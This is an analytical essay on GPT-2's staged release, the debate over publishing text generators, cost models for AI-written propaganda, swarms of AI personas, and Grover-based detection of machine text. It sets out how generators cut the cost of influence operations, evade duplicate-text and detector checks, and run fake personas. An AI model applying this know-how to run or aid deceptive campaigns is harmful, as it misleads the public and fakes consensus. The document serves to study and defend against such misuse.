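# Dual-use concerns about neural text generators: misinformation, impersonation and whether open research defends against them

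## What was feared of text generators in 2019, and the terms of the dispute

A text generator, which researchers usually call a large language model, is a neural network trained to predict the next piece of a text. It writes by repeatedly predicting the next piece and adding it to the end. In February 2019 OpenAI, a San Francisco laboratory, announced a text generator called GPT-2 but declined to publish the full version, because its staff feared that people would use it to deceive others. Researchers have argued ever since over whether such programs will mainly be used to deceive people, and whether publishing them and studying how to detect their output protects the public. Many of the current arguments about far stronger systems appeared within weeks of GPT-2's announcement.

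### How a text generator writes

Given the opening "The minister denied the", a text generator computes a probability for every word in its vocabulary: perhaps 30 per cent for "allegations", 10 per cent for "report" and almost nothing for "giraffe". (Strictly, the vocabulary consists of tokens, which are words or fragments of words.) The probability of a whole passage is the product of these steps, each conditional on everything before it:

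P(w₁, w₂, …, wₙ) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × … × P(wₙ | w₁, …, wₙ₋₁)

During training, a computer compares the network's probabilities for the next word in a real text with the word that actually follows. It then slightly adjusts the network's internal numbers, called parameters or weights, to give the real word a higher probability next time. According to OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019), GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters and was trained on 40 gigabytes of text from 8 million web pages. OpenAI used only pages from Reddit links that had earned at least three points from other users, a rough sign that somebody had found the page worth reading.

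To write, the program has to pick one word using all those probabilities. Always taking the most likely word tends to give dull, repetitive text, so most programs sample, which means they draw a word at random, with more likely words coming up more often. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favours likely words, and another, top-k, restricts it to the k most likely words. Because the draw is random, the same opening can lead to a different continuation each time. A person who wants a thousand comments in favour of a policy can therefore generate a thousand different comments instead of copying one.

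People can steer a text generator with a prompt, an opening whose subject and style the program continues. They can also fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples of the kind of text they want. OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-2 on Amazon reviews and could then generate reviews with a chosen star rating and product category.

For most of the history of computing, a page of coherent prose was good evidence that a person had written it. A former OpenAI intern, writing in KDnuggets' *OpenAI’s GPT-2* (2019), remembered searching through a dialogue system's output in late 2016 for a single sentence that sounded plausible in context. GPT-2 could sustain a story for a page. OpenAI measured the improvement with perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely words a model is choosing between at each step, so lower is better. On LAMBADA, a test in which the missing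 word is predictable only from the wider passage, GPT-2 scored 8.6. The previous record was 99, and OpenAI estimated that human readers would score about 1 or 2.

Training of this kind means that fluent text no longer implies a human author. The network is scored on how well it matches what people write, so its output comes to resemble human writing, but nothing in the procedure checks whether a sentence is true or whether anybody stands behind it. The technology site The Next Web printed a news report that GPT-2 produced from a two-sentence prompt about the theft of a train carriage of nuclear material in Cincinnati. The report included a statement from the Department of Energy and quotations from an Energy Secretary who did not exist. It is convincing at the speed at which people usually read news, but a slower reading shows that it doesn't make sense. The material turns out to have come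 from a university research site, and the invented secretary promises to "secure the theft".

The full model could not do even this reliably. OpenAI reported that the model produced reasonable samples about half the time on familiar topics such as Brexit, did worse on technical ones, and sometimes described fires burning under water.

### The fears and the words for them

A technology is dual-use when people can use it for both beneficial and harmful purposes. OpenAI expected GPT-2's successors to lead to writing assistants and better translation and speech recognition. It also listed four malicious uses: writing misleading news articles, impersonating others online, automating abusive or faked social media posts, and automating spam and phishing (messages that trick people into handing over passwords or money).

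The list mixes several kinds of deceit. Misinformation is false or misleading content, whatever the motives of the person who spreads it. Disinformation is such content spread with intent to deceive, so somebody who shares an invented story in good faith spreads misinformation but not disinformation. An influence operation is a coordinated and usually covert effort to shift opinion, often by a state, and often through fake accounts or fake news outlets.

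Impersonation covers text falsely presented as coming from a particular person or institution, such as an email in a bank's name, and text presented as the work of a person who does not exist. Eric Zelikman, a Stanford student who defended OpenAI in The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* (2019), worried most about these invented people. He argued that a generator would free anyone faking public support for a cause from having to choose between copying one text many times, which is easy to spot, and paying people to write many texts, which is slow and expensive.

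A model has open weights when its developer publishes the parameters for download. Anyone with suitable hardware can then run or fine-tune the model without the developer seeing, and the developer cannot recall the copies. Many people call such models "open source", although Hyperdimensional's *Free as in Speech, or Free as in Beer?* notes that some researchers reserve that name for models whose training data is also public. A hosted model runs only on the provider's servers, where the provider can refuse requests, monitor use and ban accounts.

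### The staged release of GPT-2

On 14 February 2019 OpenAI published a paper, sampling code and a small version of GPT-2 with about 8 per cent of the full model's parameters. It withheld the full weights, the training code and the dataset. OpenAI called the decision an experiment, said "we are not sure that it is the right decision today", and conceded that other researchers had the skill to reproduce the work and publish it. It hoped to limit how many organisations could do so at first, and to give the field time to talk. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) later described the purpose as buying time to test the model for bias, prepare for misuse and let society adjust.

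In May OpenAI replaced its refusal with a staged release, publishing progressively larger models over months to study the effects of each before releasing the next. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), the company's full report on the episode, describes the stages.

| Date in 2019 | Parameters | What else OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| 14 February | 124 million | Published the paper and sampling code |
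| May | 355 million | Published a large set of GPT-2 outputs for research on detection; gave selected partners the bigger models |
| 20 August | 774 million | Published a legal agreement for sharing models between organisations |
| 5 November | 1.5 billion | Published a detector, a program that judges whether a machine wrote a text |

(OpenAI's first announcements gave the three smaller sizes as 117, 345 and 762 million. They are the same models.)

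When OpenAI made its last release of GPT-2, it reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far". It had seen people discuss using the model for spam and phishing, but had found no instance of such use. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies had meanwhile shown that misuse was possible by fine-tuning GPT-2 to write propaganda for four ideologies, including white supremacy and jihadist Islamism.

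I think most readers would grant that the absence of observed misuse does not prove much, given what OpenAI could observe. For most of the nine months the public had only the weaker models, and OpenAI could not see what people did with downloaded weights on their own machines. It acknowledged that it could not be aware of every threat. The finding does count against the most alarmed predictions of February, that a flood of machine-written text would quickly follow release, but it is only weak evidence against covert use by a competent propagandist.

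### The objections

The decision offended many researchers because it went against the customs of their field. Shevlane explains in *The Artefacts of Intelligence* that AI researchers expect one another to publish code and models along with a paper, both because nothing describes a model with billions of parameters better than the model itself and because others can then check that it performs as its makers say. Models were therefore treated as scientific objects, and nobody inspected them as potentially hazardous machines. This gave them a kind of "diplomatic immunity" that OpenAI was proposing to end.

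Some critics thought the claims of danger were meant to attract attention, and François Chollet, who created the programming library Keras, called the affair a publicity stunt, according to VentureBeat. Matt Gardner, a researcher in language processing, complained that journalists had seen results from the large model under embargo while no researcher he knew of had. Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, joked that every new human can also generate fake news, and asked whether people should stop making babies. Headlines about an AI too dangerous to release worsened the dispute, although OpenAI's representatives said they were concerned about text generators in general and simply could not be sure this one was safe.

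The charge of hype was partly right, because GPT-2 contained no real algorithmic advance and was a larger version of a model that OpenAI had published the year before. But Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the teaching and research group fast.ai who had helped to develop some of the techniques behind such models, pointed out in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2* (Howard, 2019) that academics care about whether a method is new, while the public has reason to care about what a program can do. He reported that every layperson he had spoken to was stunned. He ended his essay undecided about release.

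Anima Anandkumar, then a research director at the chip maker Nvidia, made the more serious complaint that withholding the model would harm students and academics with the least access to resources and do little to stop malicious actors from building their own. Hugh Zhang, an editor at the online magazine The Gradient, wrote there in *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* (2019) that outsiders could not verify OpenAI's results without running the model, and that OpenAI had hand-picked its showpiece samples. Zhang would have accepted a short delay if OpenAI had committed to a release date.

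Howard had estimated that replication would cost about $50,000 in rented computing for a month's training, perhaps double that with trial and error. He guessed that another organisation would need at least a couple of months. Two replication attempts by students tested these estimates.

Connor Leahy, an undergraduate in Munich, trained a full-size model that summer and at first meant to publish it. He had used at least as much hardware as OpenAI, but his *Addendum* on the model's quality gives its LAMBADA perplexity as 109, against 8.6 for OpenAI's original, and he doubted that it wrote even as well as OpenAI's smallest version. Small differences in the training set-up had made it worse. Leahy decided not to release the model, partly because somebody might build a better one from it and partly because he had come to want to support the idea of restraint.

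At Brown University, two master's students with no earlier experience in language modelling got much further. *OpenGPT-2*, by Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues, describes a 1.5-billion-parameter copy of GPT-2 with perplexities similar to the original's on most datasets. They adapted the published code of Grover, a generator from another laboratory, used about $50,000 of cloud computing donated by Google, and published the weights. On 20 August OpenAI noted that nobody had yet released a model of that size, and by 29 August the Brown copy was in the news. The students had also built a substitute for OpenAI's unpublished dataset, and Brown University's *Four years later, AI language dataset created by Brown graduate students* (2023) reports new interest in it after chatbots became popular.

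Replication was easy for people with free computing and somebody else's working code, and rather hard without the right details. OpenAI's delay gave the public about six extra months. By August, more than five groups had told OpenAI that they had replicated GPT-2, and Nvidia had trained a model five times its size. This suggests that a well-funded government could have had its own copy before the students did. Zelikman had acknowledged this difficulty with his own position, writing that the actors with the most to gain from a generator were the ones who could afford to build it.

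The delay may still have been useful as a precedent. Several laboratories, including Grover's makers, temporarily withheld their own largest models. Chip Huyen, an engineer at Nvidia, told MIT Technology Review (*OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI*, 2019) that staged release did little good in this case because the work was so easy to replicate, but that later projects would now see it as an option. GPT-2's stages were about three months apart, and *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) warns that serious research on social effects can take anywhere from weeks to years.

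Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director, guessed in Datanami's *The AI That Writes Fake News* (2019) that the technology would be usable for disinformation in "one or two years". Five years later, in an essay excerpted in Willison's *GPT-2 five years later* (2024), Clark concluded that forecasts of AI risks often come true eventually, but that forecasters have a poor record of predicting when, at what scale and how severely.

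### Three positions

By late 2026, text generators hold long conversations, write reports and software with little help, and have more than a billion users. A hobbyist could already reproduce the smallest GPT-2 by May 2024. Willison's *Reproducing GPT-2 (124M) in llm.c in 90 minutes for $20* (2024) records that the engineer Andrej Karpathy showed how to do it for $20 that month. The field now agrees that a machine can write a plausible paragraph, but it is divided among three positions on what follows from that.

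People who share OpenAI's original fear hold that text generators make deception easier. Propagandists and fraudsters used to need someone to write every message, and now they can produce fluent text with hardly any human work. If this view is right, those who adopt generators should persuade more people, or steal more money, for the same effort.

Howard's essay and the Brown students' release both lean towards the view that open release and detection research favour defenders. On this view, determined attackers will get a generator anyway, so secrecy mostly hinders the people who would study machine text and learn to recognise it. The argument holds only if detectors work outside the laboratory and defenders use what researchers publish.

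Sceptics of both OpenAI's critics and its defenders hold that misinformation was never limited by a shortage of writing. There was already plenty of false text before 2019, and plenty of people willing to write more, but liars still needed an audience that would see the lie and trust its source. LeCun's joke about babies relies on much the same idea. If the sceptics are right, neither withholding GPT-2 nor publishing it could have made much difference to how many people were deceived.

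## The case that fluent machine text makes deception cheaper

OpenAI disagreed from the start with the sceptics' claim that writing was never scarce, which is partly a claim about costs. In February 2019 it wrote that "technologies are reducing the cost of generating fake content and waging disinformation campaigns". It gave no figures, and based its view on GPT-2's samples and earlier work on synthetic images, audio and video. Other researchers later tried generators on propagandists' tasks, and one of them estimated the savings in dollars.

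### Two threat assessments

In May 2021, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, published *Truth, Lies, and Automation*, an early test of GPT-3 on six tasks common in disinformation campaigns. GPT-3 is a successor to GPT-2 with over a hundred times as many parameters.

GPT-3 did best at writing many short, varied messages on a set theme, such as climate change denial. It could also expand a headline into a story and rewrite a news article with a different slant, although the researchers tested the rewriting only on a small scale. It easily imitated the style of the QAnon conspiracy theory, but the researchers could not tell how potential followers would react. For messages aimed at particular groups or meant to change minds on foreign policy, they paired GPT-3 with a person who wrote the prompts and picked the best results.

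CSET expected that skilled operators with a generator such as GPT-3 would write far more messages of passable or good quality, and it called a flood of them plausible but not inevitable. Axios' *The disinformation threat from text-generating AI* (2021) quotes its judgement that "no currently existing autonomous system could replace the entirety of the IRA", the Internet Research Agency, a Russian organisation whose employees posed as American activists on social media around the 2016 election. CSET considered its results a low estimate, since a hostile government would have more resources and fewer scruples.

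*Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* (Goldstein, Sastry and colleagues, 2023), by a team from OpenAI, CSET and the Stanford Internet Observatory, attributes the past limits on influence operations to scarce resources, weak or badly pitched messages, and platforms that found and removed the accounts. The team judged with high confidence that propagandists would find text generators useful. They were much less sure how propagandists would use them, and described particular uses as possibilities.

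### How a generator could help

Text generators make deception cheaper most directly by drafting messages that operators used to pay writers to produce. An operator can keep the savings or spend them on more posts. Higher volume suits campaigns that aim only to distract people from an awkward story, because the quality of each post hardly matters. Other campaigns can use volume to test many versions of a message and keep the ones that work. Volume can also distort public consultations. Goldstein and colleagues describe a Harvard medical student who submitted comments generated by GPT-2 to Idaho's 2019 consultation on its Medicaid programme. Volunteers could not tell them from comments that people had written.

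Varied wording helps an operator stay hidden, as Zelikman argued about faked public support. Copying has exposed long articles as well as short posts. Russian military intelligence ran a site called Inside Syria Media Center under the names of invented journalists, and an editor elsewhere grew suspicious when the journalists plagiarised one another. With a text generator, the operators would not have needed to copy. *Large Language Models in Misinformation Ecosystems* (Wei, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reviews attacks that go further, using a generator to rewrite a false claim until an automatic detector no longer flags it.

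Text generators that write fluently in foreign languages remove another set of clues. According to Goldstein and colleagues, investigators have identified fake accounts from a misused idiom, a repeated grammatical error, or a backtick typed where a native speaker would use an apostrophe.

Tailoring means writing a different version for each kind of reader. Websites could always send young and old visitors to different articles, but somebody had to write each one, and no staff could cover every combination of age, region and politics. The value of tailoring depends on how much better a tailored message persuades than a single good one. A chatbot can go further by answering a reader's objections in live conversation. An agent, which is a text generator connected to a memory and to tools, can run the account as well as write for it, because it can read a feed, choose what to do and post.

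These mechanisms would help different people and leave different evidence.

| Mechanism | Who would gain most | What observers should see if it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Lower cost per message | Firms that sell propaganda; groups too poor to hire writers | Lower prices for campaigns, and new operators |
| More output | Campaigns that aim to distract or to swamp a consultation | Effects that grow with the number of posts |
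| Wording that does not repeat | Operators of large networks of fake accounts | Networks that last longer, and fewer discoveries through duplicate text |
| Foreign-language fluency | States and criminals working abroad | Campaigns in new languages, without the old mistakes |
| Tailoring | Campaigns that hold data on their readers | Tailored messages that beat a single good one |
| Live conversation | Fraudsters, and propagandists who court individuals | Long machine-run exchanges that end in a payment or a changed mind |
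| Agents that run accounts | Very small teams | Large, adaptive networks with a handful of people behind them |

Researchers can test tailoring and conversation in experiments, but concealment is harder to check because undiscovered networks can't be counted. A low number of known cases could mean that few operators use generators, or that many use them well enough to avoid detection.

### Swarms of AI personas

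The best-known recent warning is *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025), which *Science* published in January 2026. It defines a malicious swarm as a set of AI-controlled agents that have persistent identities and memories, coordinate towards shared goals while varying their tone and content, adapt in real time to the responses of people and platforms, need little human oversight, and can work across several platforms.

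The central worry is false consensus. People judge what is normal partly by what others seem to think, and a crowd's combined judgement is reliable only if its members judge independently. If one operator ran a thousand personas, each with its own voice, they would look like a thousand independent opinions but carry only as much information as one. Older botnets also tried to fake consensus, but their accounts repeated slogans on a schedule. A swarm of AI personas could argue back, remember earlier conversations, test versions of a message on live audiences and spread the most effective ones.

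Schroeder and colleagues contrast this with the Internet Research Agency's work on Twitter in 2016, which they take as an example of how costly and slow operations are when people run them by hand. One per cent of users saw 70 per cent of the agency's content, and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. The example is weak support for the argument, because we would also expect such narrow exposure if the agency's real difficulty was reaching readers.

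The warning is mostly about what could happen, and its authors say so. "We're not predicting outcomes, but the capability curve is clear," one of them, Jonas Kunst, says in UBC's *Swarms of coordinated AI bots can flood online communities and threaten democracy* (2026), a news release from the University of British Columbia. In October 2026 Kunst and the article's lead author, Daniel Thilo Schroeder, writing with a different group of colleagues, reported no clear evidence that fully autonomous swarms were running influence operations at scale. Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms*, set out a ladder of four levels:

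1. People use a generator to write, translate or vary messages.
2. People direct a set of distinct artificial personas.
3. Agents adapt their messages and targets with reduced supervision.
4. Agents also revise the campaign's intermediate goals and divide up the work themselves.

They expect mixed teams of people and programs to come before full autonomy. Local people can supply working accounts, cultural knowledge and an established reputation, none of which a generator has.

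*IO Factory* (Olejnik, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes an artificial social network of up to 100,000 agents, some running a campaign and others playing the public. The researchers compared each run with a matching run that had no campaign, and measured how far the simulated public's beliefs moved. But they set the rules by which a post changes a simulated belief, and they make no claim about persuasion in the real world. The experiment is therefore evidence that software can coordinate the parts of a campaign of this size, but it does not test whether anyone would believe it.

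### What a usable post costs

A generator might save nothing if a person had to read twenty bad drafts to find a good one. Musser (2023), in *A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations*, worked out when the saving is real. A human-written post costs w / L, where w is the writer's hourly wage and L is the number of posts written in an hour. If a program writes the drafts and a person checks them, the cost is

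cost of a usable post = (w / (α × L) + IC) / p

α is how many times faster a person can generate and review a draft than write a post, IC is the computing cost of one draft, and p is the share of drafts that are usable, perhaps after light editing. The part in brackets is the cost of one reviewed draft. Dividing by p spreads the cost of the rejected drafts over the usable ones.

Suppose a writer earns $6 an hour and writes 15 posts in that time, so each post costs 40 cents. If reviewing a machine-written draft is six times as fast as writing a post, the same person can review 90 drafts an hour at 6.7 cents each. If the computing for each draft costs another cent, the total is 7.7 cents.

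| Share of drafts that are usable | Cost of a usable post |
|---|---|
| 10% | 77 cents |
| 19% | 40 cents (same as the human writer) |
| 25% | 31 cents |
| 50% | 15 cents |
| 75% | 10 cents |
| 100% | 8 cents |

The generator therefore saves money in this example once about one draft in five is usable. Because computing costs so little compared with labour, the condition is roughly α > 1/p, which means that in the time it takes to write one post, a person must be able to review more drafts than are needed, on average, to get a usable one.

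Musser did not know the true values, so he drew them at random from plausible ranges 10,000 times. He took wages of $1.41 to $9.53 an hour, and output of 5 to 25 posts an hour, from press reports and job advertisements about Russian operations. These ranges gave an average cost of 44 cents per human-written post. For the speed of reviewing, he used a range of 2 to 10, borrowed from studies of programmers who work with AI suggestions.

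On average, the generator broke even when 25 per cent of its drafts were usable, with a 95 per cent interval from 12 to 51 per cent. If 75 per cent were usable, a propagandist would save about $3 million over ten million posts, or roughly two-thirds of the writing bill, with an interval from $430,000 to $9.4 million. These figures are rough, but the break-even point is low enough that the generator could still save money even if the estimate were off by a good deal. GPT-2 already produced reasonable text about half the time on familiar topics, though being reasonable is a looser standard than being usable in a campaign.

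The provider of a hosted model can raise the cost of a campaign by banning propagandists' accounts. Musser assumed that a worker would lose between half an hour and two hours to each ban. If the only alternative were human writing, a propagandist would give up a model that produces usable drafts 75 per cent of the time once the provider caught about one draft in 25. But if a model with open weights is available, the propagandist can switch to it and avoid monitoring. If the open model is 90 per cent as reliable as the hosted one and both produce usable drafts more than half the time, even ideal monitoring of the hosted model adds less than $250,000 to the cost of a campaign of ten million posts.

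Musser's most dated assumption, made when GPT-4 was new, is that a person must check every draft. Olejnik (2025), in *AI Propaganda factories with language models*, gave eight political personas to four models small enough for ordinary hardware and had them reply to posts from 180 Reddit discussions. A model running on the same kind of equipment graded all 11,520 replies, with no human rater. Olejnik concluded that small groups could now automate the whole process of writing and checking.

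The grades are less reliable than that conclusion. They measured whether a reply suited its persona, not whether it persuaded anyone. The grader was a version of one of the four models under test, and nobody compared its marks with human judgement. An operator who relied on such a grader would save money only if it rejected the same drafts the operator would have.

If it did, the reviewer's wage would drop out of the formula. With 75 per cent of drafts usable, the post in the example above would cost 1.3 cents instead of 10, and nearly all of that would be computing costs, which Musser found almost irrelevant. This saves less money than the earlier fall from 40 cents to 10, but it greatly reduces staffing. Writing ten million posts by hand at 15 an hour takes about 330 working years. Reviewing enough drafts to get the same number takes about 74, and automatic grading needs hardly anyone.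 Making drafts more reliable would save much less, since even perfect drafts would lower the cost of a human-reviewed post only from 10 cents to 8.

### Whether writing was ever scarce

Cheaper text does more harm only if the cost of producing it was holding deceivers back, and for large states it probably was not. Musser cites an estimate that the Chinese government, without text generators, fabricates about 448 million social media comments a year. Twitter's public data on state-linked accounts contain roughly 5 million Russian tweets from late 2018 to the end of 2021. That is certainly an undercount, but at 30 cents a post, a generator would have saved about $1.5 million over three years. By comparison, the Internet Research Agency reportedly had a budget of $10 million in 2014 alone.

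Propagandists also have expenses other than writing. Musser notes that maintaining a large network of fake accounts often costs more than producing its content, but his model leaves out that expense. Propagandists also do not always adopt what would save them money. For example, a government office that gains status from having a large staff has little reason to reduce it.

People who think text generators make deception cheaper can accept most of this and reply that scarcity was real for small operators and in languages that operators did not know. A single activist who writes 15 posts an hour needs about 20 months of full-time work to write 50,000. With a generator and a person reviewing its output, the job takes between four and five months, and with automatic grading it takes almost no labour. One researcher fine-tuned a public model on posts from the forum 4chan and had it publish more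 than 30,000 new ones there. The market for hired propaganda may be changing in the same way. Shawn Eib, an investigator at the detection firm Alethea, says in Axios' *Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era* that generative AI is "bringing down that cost of entry enough that a lot more firms" can offer such services.

The reply is persuasive about labour but less so about influence. Users of 4chan can post anonymously without an account, and Idaho's consultation invited comments from the public, so neither experiment had to build a following or maintain a network of accounts. A small group on a large social network would still have to do both. Schroeder and colleagues similarly write in their study of Africa that cheap text from locally run models does not establish the cost of a complete campaign.

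The evidence for a shortage of fluent writers is better, because operators took risks to get around it. After the plagiarism at Inside Syria Media Center came to light, people linked to the Internet Research Agency hired freelance journalists who did not know whom they were working for. Some of the journalists looked into their employers and exposed them. Operators with enough fluent, loyal writers would not have needed to take that risk. A generator removes the need for such recruits and may also let operators build believable personas where they previously had to settle for volume.

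However, attackers do not benefit equally in every language. Models still perform worse in many African languages than in English, and can write grammatical sentences that miss local politics entirely. The same lack of data also hurts defenders by weakening automatic moderation and fact-checking. Attackers can also hire local people or write in a dominant regional language. The cost argument is therefore strongest for small groups, and for foreign operators who write in widely used languages they do not speak well. If it is right, the effects should appear among these attackers before they appear in the largest state campaigns.

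## The case that publishing generators helps defenders

Defenders who can run a text generator can produce thousands of examples of its writing and train a detector on them. In May 2019, three months after OpenAI withheld GPT-2, a team from the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence used this point to argue for publishing generators. Their paper, *Defending Against Neural Fake News* (Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues, 2019), described Grover, a generator of fake news articles, and reported that the best detector of Grover's articles was Grover itself. If developers kept generators private, the team wrote, "there will be little recourse against adversarial attacks".

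### A contest between adversary and verifier

Computer security engineers practise threat modelling, which means working out how an attacker could break a system before anyone tries. Zellers and colleagues did the same for machine-written news by describing a contest between an adversary and a verifier. The adversary generates false articles that must go viral or persuade, and must look real to both readers and the verifier. The verifier classifies articles as real or fake.

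The verifier has unlimited real news to learn from but few articles by any particular adversary. A social media platform is in the same position. It gets labelled examples of an operation's writing when it blocks the operation's accounts, but it has almost none from accounts opened last week.

GPT-2 was poorly suited to propaganda because it only continued whatever opening a person typed. A propagandist needs an article on a chosen subject, in the style of a chosen outlet, with a headline and a byline. Researchers built Grover to test whether a generator could produce such articles.

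### How Grover writes an article

Grover treats an article as five fields and models their joint probability:

P(domain, date, authors, headline, body)

The domain is the outlet's web address, which indicates what style to write in. A generator that always produced the fields in the same order could not write a headline to suit a finished article, but training it on every possible order would mean covering 5! = 120 of them. Zellers and colleagues instead split each training article's fields at random into two groups and trained the network to predict the first group and then the second, with a fixed order inside each group, which leaves at most 2⁵ = 32 arrangements. They also dropped individual fields 10 per cent of the time, and everything except the body 35 per cent of the time, so that Grover learned to work from whatever fields a user supplies.

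A user can, for example, give Grover the New York Times' domain, a date and the headline "Link Found Between Vaccines and Autism". Grover generates the body, then a made-up author, and can then replace the headline with one that fits the article better.

Grover has the same architecture as GPT-2 and comes in three sizes: Base (117 million parameters), Large (345 million) and Mega (1.5 billion). The team trained it on 120 gigabytes of articles from 5,000 news sites, published between December 2016 and March 2019, and kept articles from April 2019 for testing.

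The paper's samples include an editorial that appears to be by the New York Times columnist Paul Krugman. The technology site GeekWire asked Grover for a GeekWire story about Microsoft buying Nintendo and got one with a byline, share prices and a statement that neither company could be reached for comment. Like the GPT-2 story about stolen nuclear material, it is less convincing on a second reading, because the price is $60 billion in the first sentence but a few paragraphs later the two sides are arguing over $30 billion and $100 billion.

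To see whether people would trust such articles, the team had three paid raters judge each of 100 articles in four classes. Grover's versions of mainstream news scored below the originals. But when Grover rewrote articles from propaganda sites, their average trustworthiness score rose from 2.19 to 2.42 out of 3. One of the paper's referees, whose comments appear in NeurIPS's published reviews, *Defending Against Neural Fake News* (2019), suspected that Grover had simply given the propaganda the style of a respectable newspaper. The raters had judged whether an article read as though it came from a trustworthy source, which depends largely on style.

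### The detection test

For the main experiment, the team turned Grover into a detector by adding a small final layer that labels an article as written by a human or a machine. They trained it on 5,000 articles generated by Grover and 5,000 written by humans, then tested it on 8,000 others. They trained several other networks the same way, including GPT-2 and BERT. BERT reads text in both directions and cannot easily write it. For each pairing of generator and detector, they reported the result for the generator settings that had made detection hardest in a trial run.

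The table gives each detector's accuracy on articles by Grover-Mega, where guessing would score 50 per cent.

| Detector | Parameters | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Grover-Mega | 1.5 billion | 92.0% |
| Grover-Large | 345 million | 80.8% |
| BERT-Large | 345 million | 73.1% |
| GPT-2 | 345 million | 70.1% |
| Grover-Base | 117 million | 70.1% |
| BERT-Base | 117 million | 67.2% |
| GPT-2 | 117 million | 66.2% |
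| FastText (counts short word sequences) | 11 million | 63.8% |

The paper's summary compares 92 per cent for Grover with 73 per cent for the best alternative. Being related to the generator helped Grover, but size seems to have helped more, as Grover-Mega is more than four times the size of BERT-Large. When the models are the same size, Grover beats BERT by about 8 points for the larger pair and 3 for the smaller. The other 11 points of the gap come from moving from Grover-Large to Grover-Mega.

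The detector was also very closely related to the generator. The team started it from a copy of Grover-Mega saved after 700,000 training steps, and the generator was the same network after 800,000 steps. The referee who had questioned the propaganda ratings thought the result amounted to "it takes a thief to catch a thief". This referee expected that GPT-2, if trained on the same news, would also be the best detector of its own articles, and noted that the team had not tested the idea beyond Grover.

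The task became easier when the detector was given two articles with the same headline and other details and had to pick the machine-written one. Grover-Mega then scored 97.4 per cent, though a platform would rarely have such pairs.

### Why a generator recognises its own writing

Zellers and colleagues proposed that text generators leave two kinds of trace, and that an adversary who removes one creates the other.

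The first comes from exposure bias. During training, the network only predicts the next word of a human article from the human words before it, but when it writes, it has to continue from its own words. One slightly odd choice creates a context unlike those it trained on, where its predictions are worse, so the oddities build up. The team found that text Grover sampled freely had a higher perplexity than human text, and that the gap widened as the article went on.

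An adversary can limit the drift by excluding unlikely words. In nucleus sampling, or top-p, the program ranks the possible next words by probability, keeps the smallest group of most likely words whose probabilities add up to at least p, and draws only from that group. With p = 0.96, it excludes the least likely words, whose probabilities add up to at most 4 per cent.

People do use such words now and then. If the model's probabilities described human writing perfectly, the chance that a human article of n words contained none of them would be

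pⁿ

For p = 0.96, the chance that a human-written article contains none of the words the generator would have excluded as too unlikely is 1.7 per cent at 100 words and about one in 700 million at 500. A long article with none of these words is therefore almost certainly machine-written. But a detector can use this test only if it can identify which words the generator would have excluded at each point. A copy of the generator can do this almost exactly, while BERT estimates probabilities differently and would exclude different words.

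If this explanation is right, detection should be hardest when the adversary trims a little, enough to prevent drift without leaving an obvious gap. The team found this pattern, with detection hardest at settings between about 0.92 and 0.98. The explanation is still a hypothesis about what the detector uses, and another referee objected that the analysis did not really show how the network distinguishes the two kinds of article.

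People and software rely on different traces to detect generated text. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* cites an experiment by Ippolito and colleagues in which top-k text, produced by excluding unlikely words, was the hardest for human raters to identify and the easiest for automatic detectors. An adversary who tunes a generator to fool readers may therefore make the output easier for software to catch.

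### Zellers's reasons for release

Rowan Zellers, a doctoral student and the paper's first author, defended publication in The Gradient's *Why We Released Grover*. He gave three reasons.

He thought the danger was limited for the time being. Grover and GPT-2 could not write long articles of human quality, and their mistakes were easier to find in longer text. Grover also identified 96 per cent of GPT-2's news articles without having trained on any. And a propagandist would need a lot of human labour to keep either program on message.

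His second reason was that withholding a model would not stop a serious adversary, who could build one. Collecting the data for Grover-Mega cost $10,000, and training the model cost $25,000. Anyone with a government's budget could train a much larger model and would not need Grover.

Finally, Zellers argued that defensive research requires access to a model's weights. Researchers can fine-tune a published model into a detector and study how it behaves under settings its makers never tried. He considered a compromise in which researchers could query a model without downloading it, but predicted that this would either fail to prevent misuse or hinder the research.

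The first and third reasons increasingly conflict as models improve. Zellers wanted researchers to have the strongest available generator because the most effective attacks would probably use one. But his assurance that release was safe depended on the generators of 2019 being weak. Defenders have more need of the weights of stronger models, but that assurance no longer applies to them.

The second reason holds better for governments than for amateurs, as Leahy's poor copy of GPT-2 suggests. The Brown students built their copy from Grover's code, so releasing Grover helped to undo the withholding of GPT-2. Gokaslan and colleagues also borrowed the justification for releasing Grover, citing Zellers and colleagues for the view that large language models are the best way to counter machine text.

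Grover's release was more cautious than the argument for releasing it. The team put a public demonstration of the generator online and published the code and the two smaller models. It gave Grover-Mega only to researchers who applied, and more than 30 teams had received it by the time Zellers wrote his essay. In September 2019 the team dropped the application form, reasoning that other large models were already public and little harm could follow. The release was staged, like OpenAI's, but took less than four months instead of nine.

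Zellers disliked the vetting because it took a lot of time and followed rules his team had made up alone. He wanted the research community to agree on norms that favoured full reproducibility but discouraged publishing an attack before there was a defence. His rough idea was that other researchers could examine the code of a smaller model when a paper appeared, and reviewers could vote on whether the paper's authors should release the full weights.

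### What OpenAI gave defenders

OpenAI let researchers study text from the larger versions of GPT-2 before it released the models themselves. In May 2019, when only the two smaller versions were public, it published text generated by all four. The training set contained two million generated samples and 250,000 human documents. The generated samples included 500,000 from each model, half with each word drawn from the full vocabulary and half with each word drawn from the 40 most likely. OpenAI also added samples from a version fine-tuned to write Amazon reviews.

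OpenAI's first detector used only the frequencies of words and pairs of words. OpenAI reported these accuracies:

| Model | Drawn freely | Drawn from the 40 most likely words |
|---|---|---|
| 117 million | 88% | 97% |
| 345 million | 89% | 95% |
| 762 million | 77% | 94% |
| 1.5 billion | 74% | 93% |

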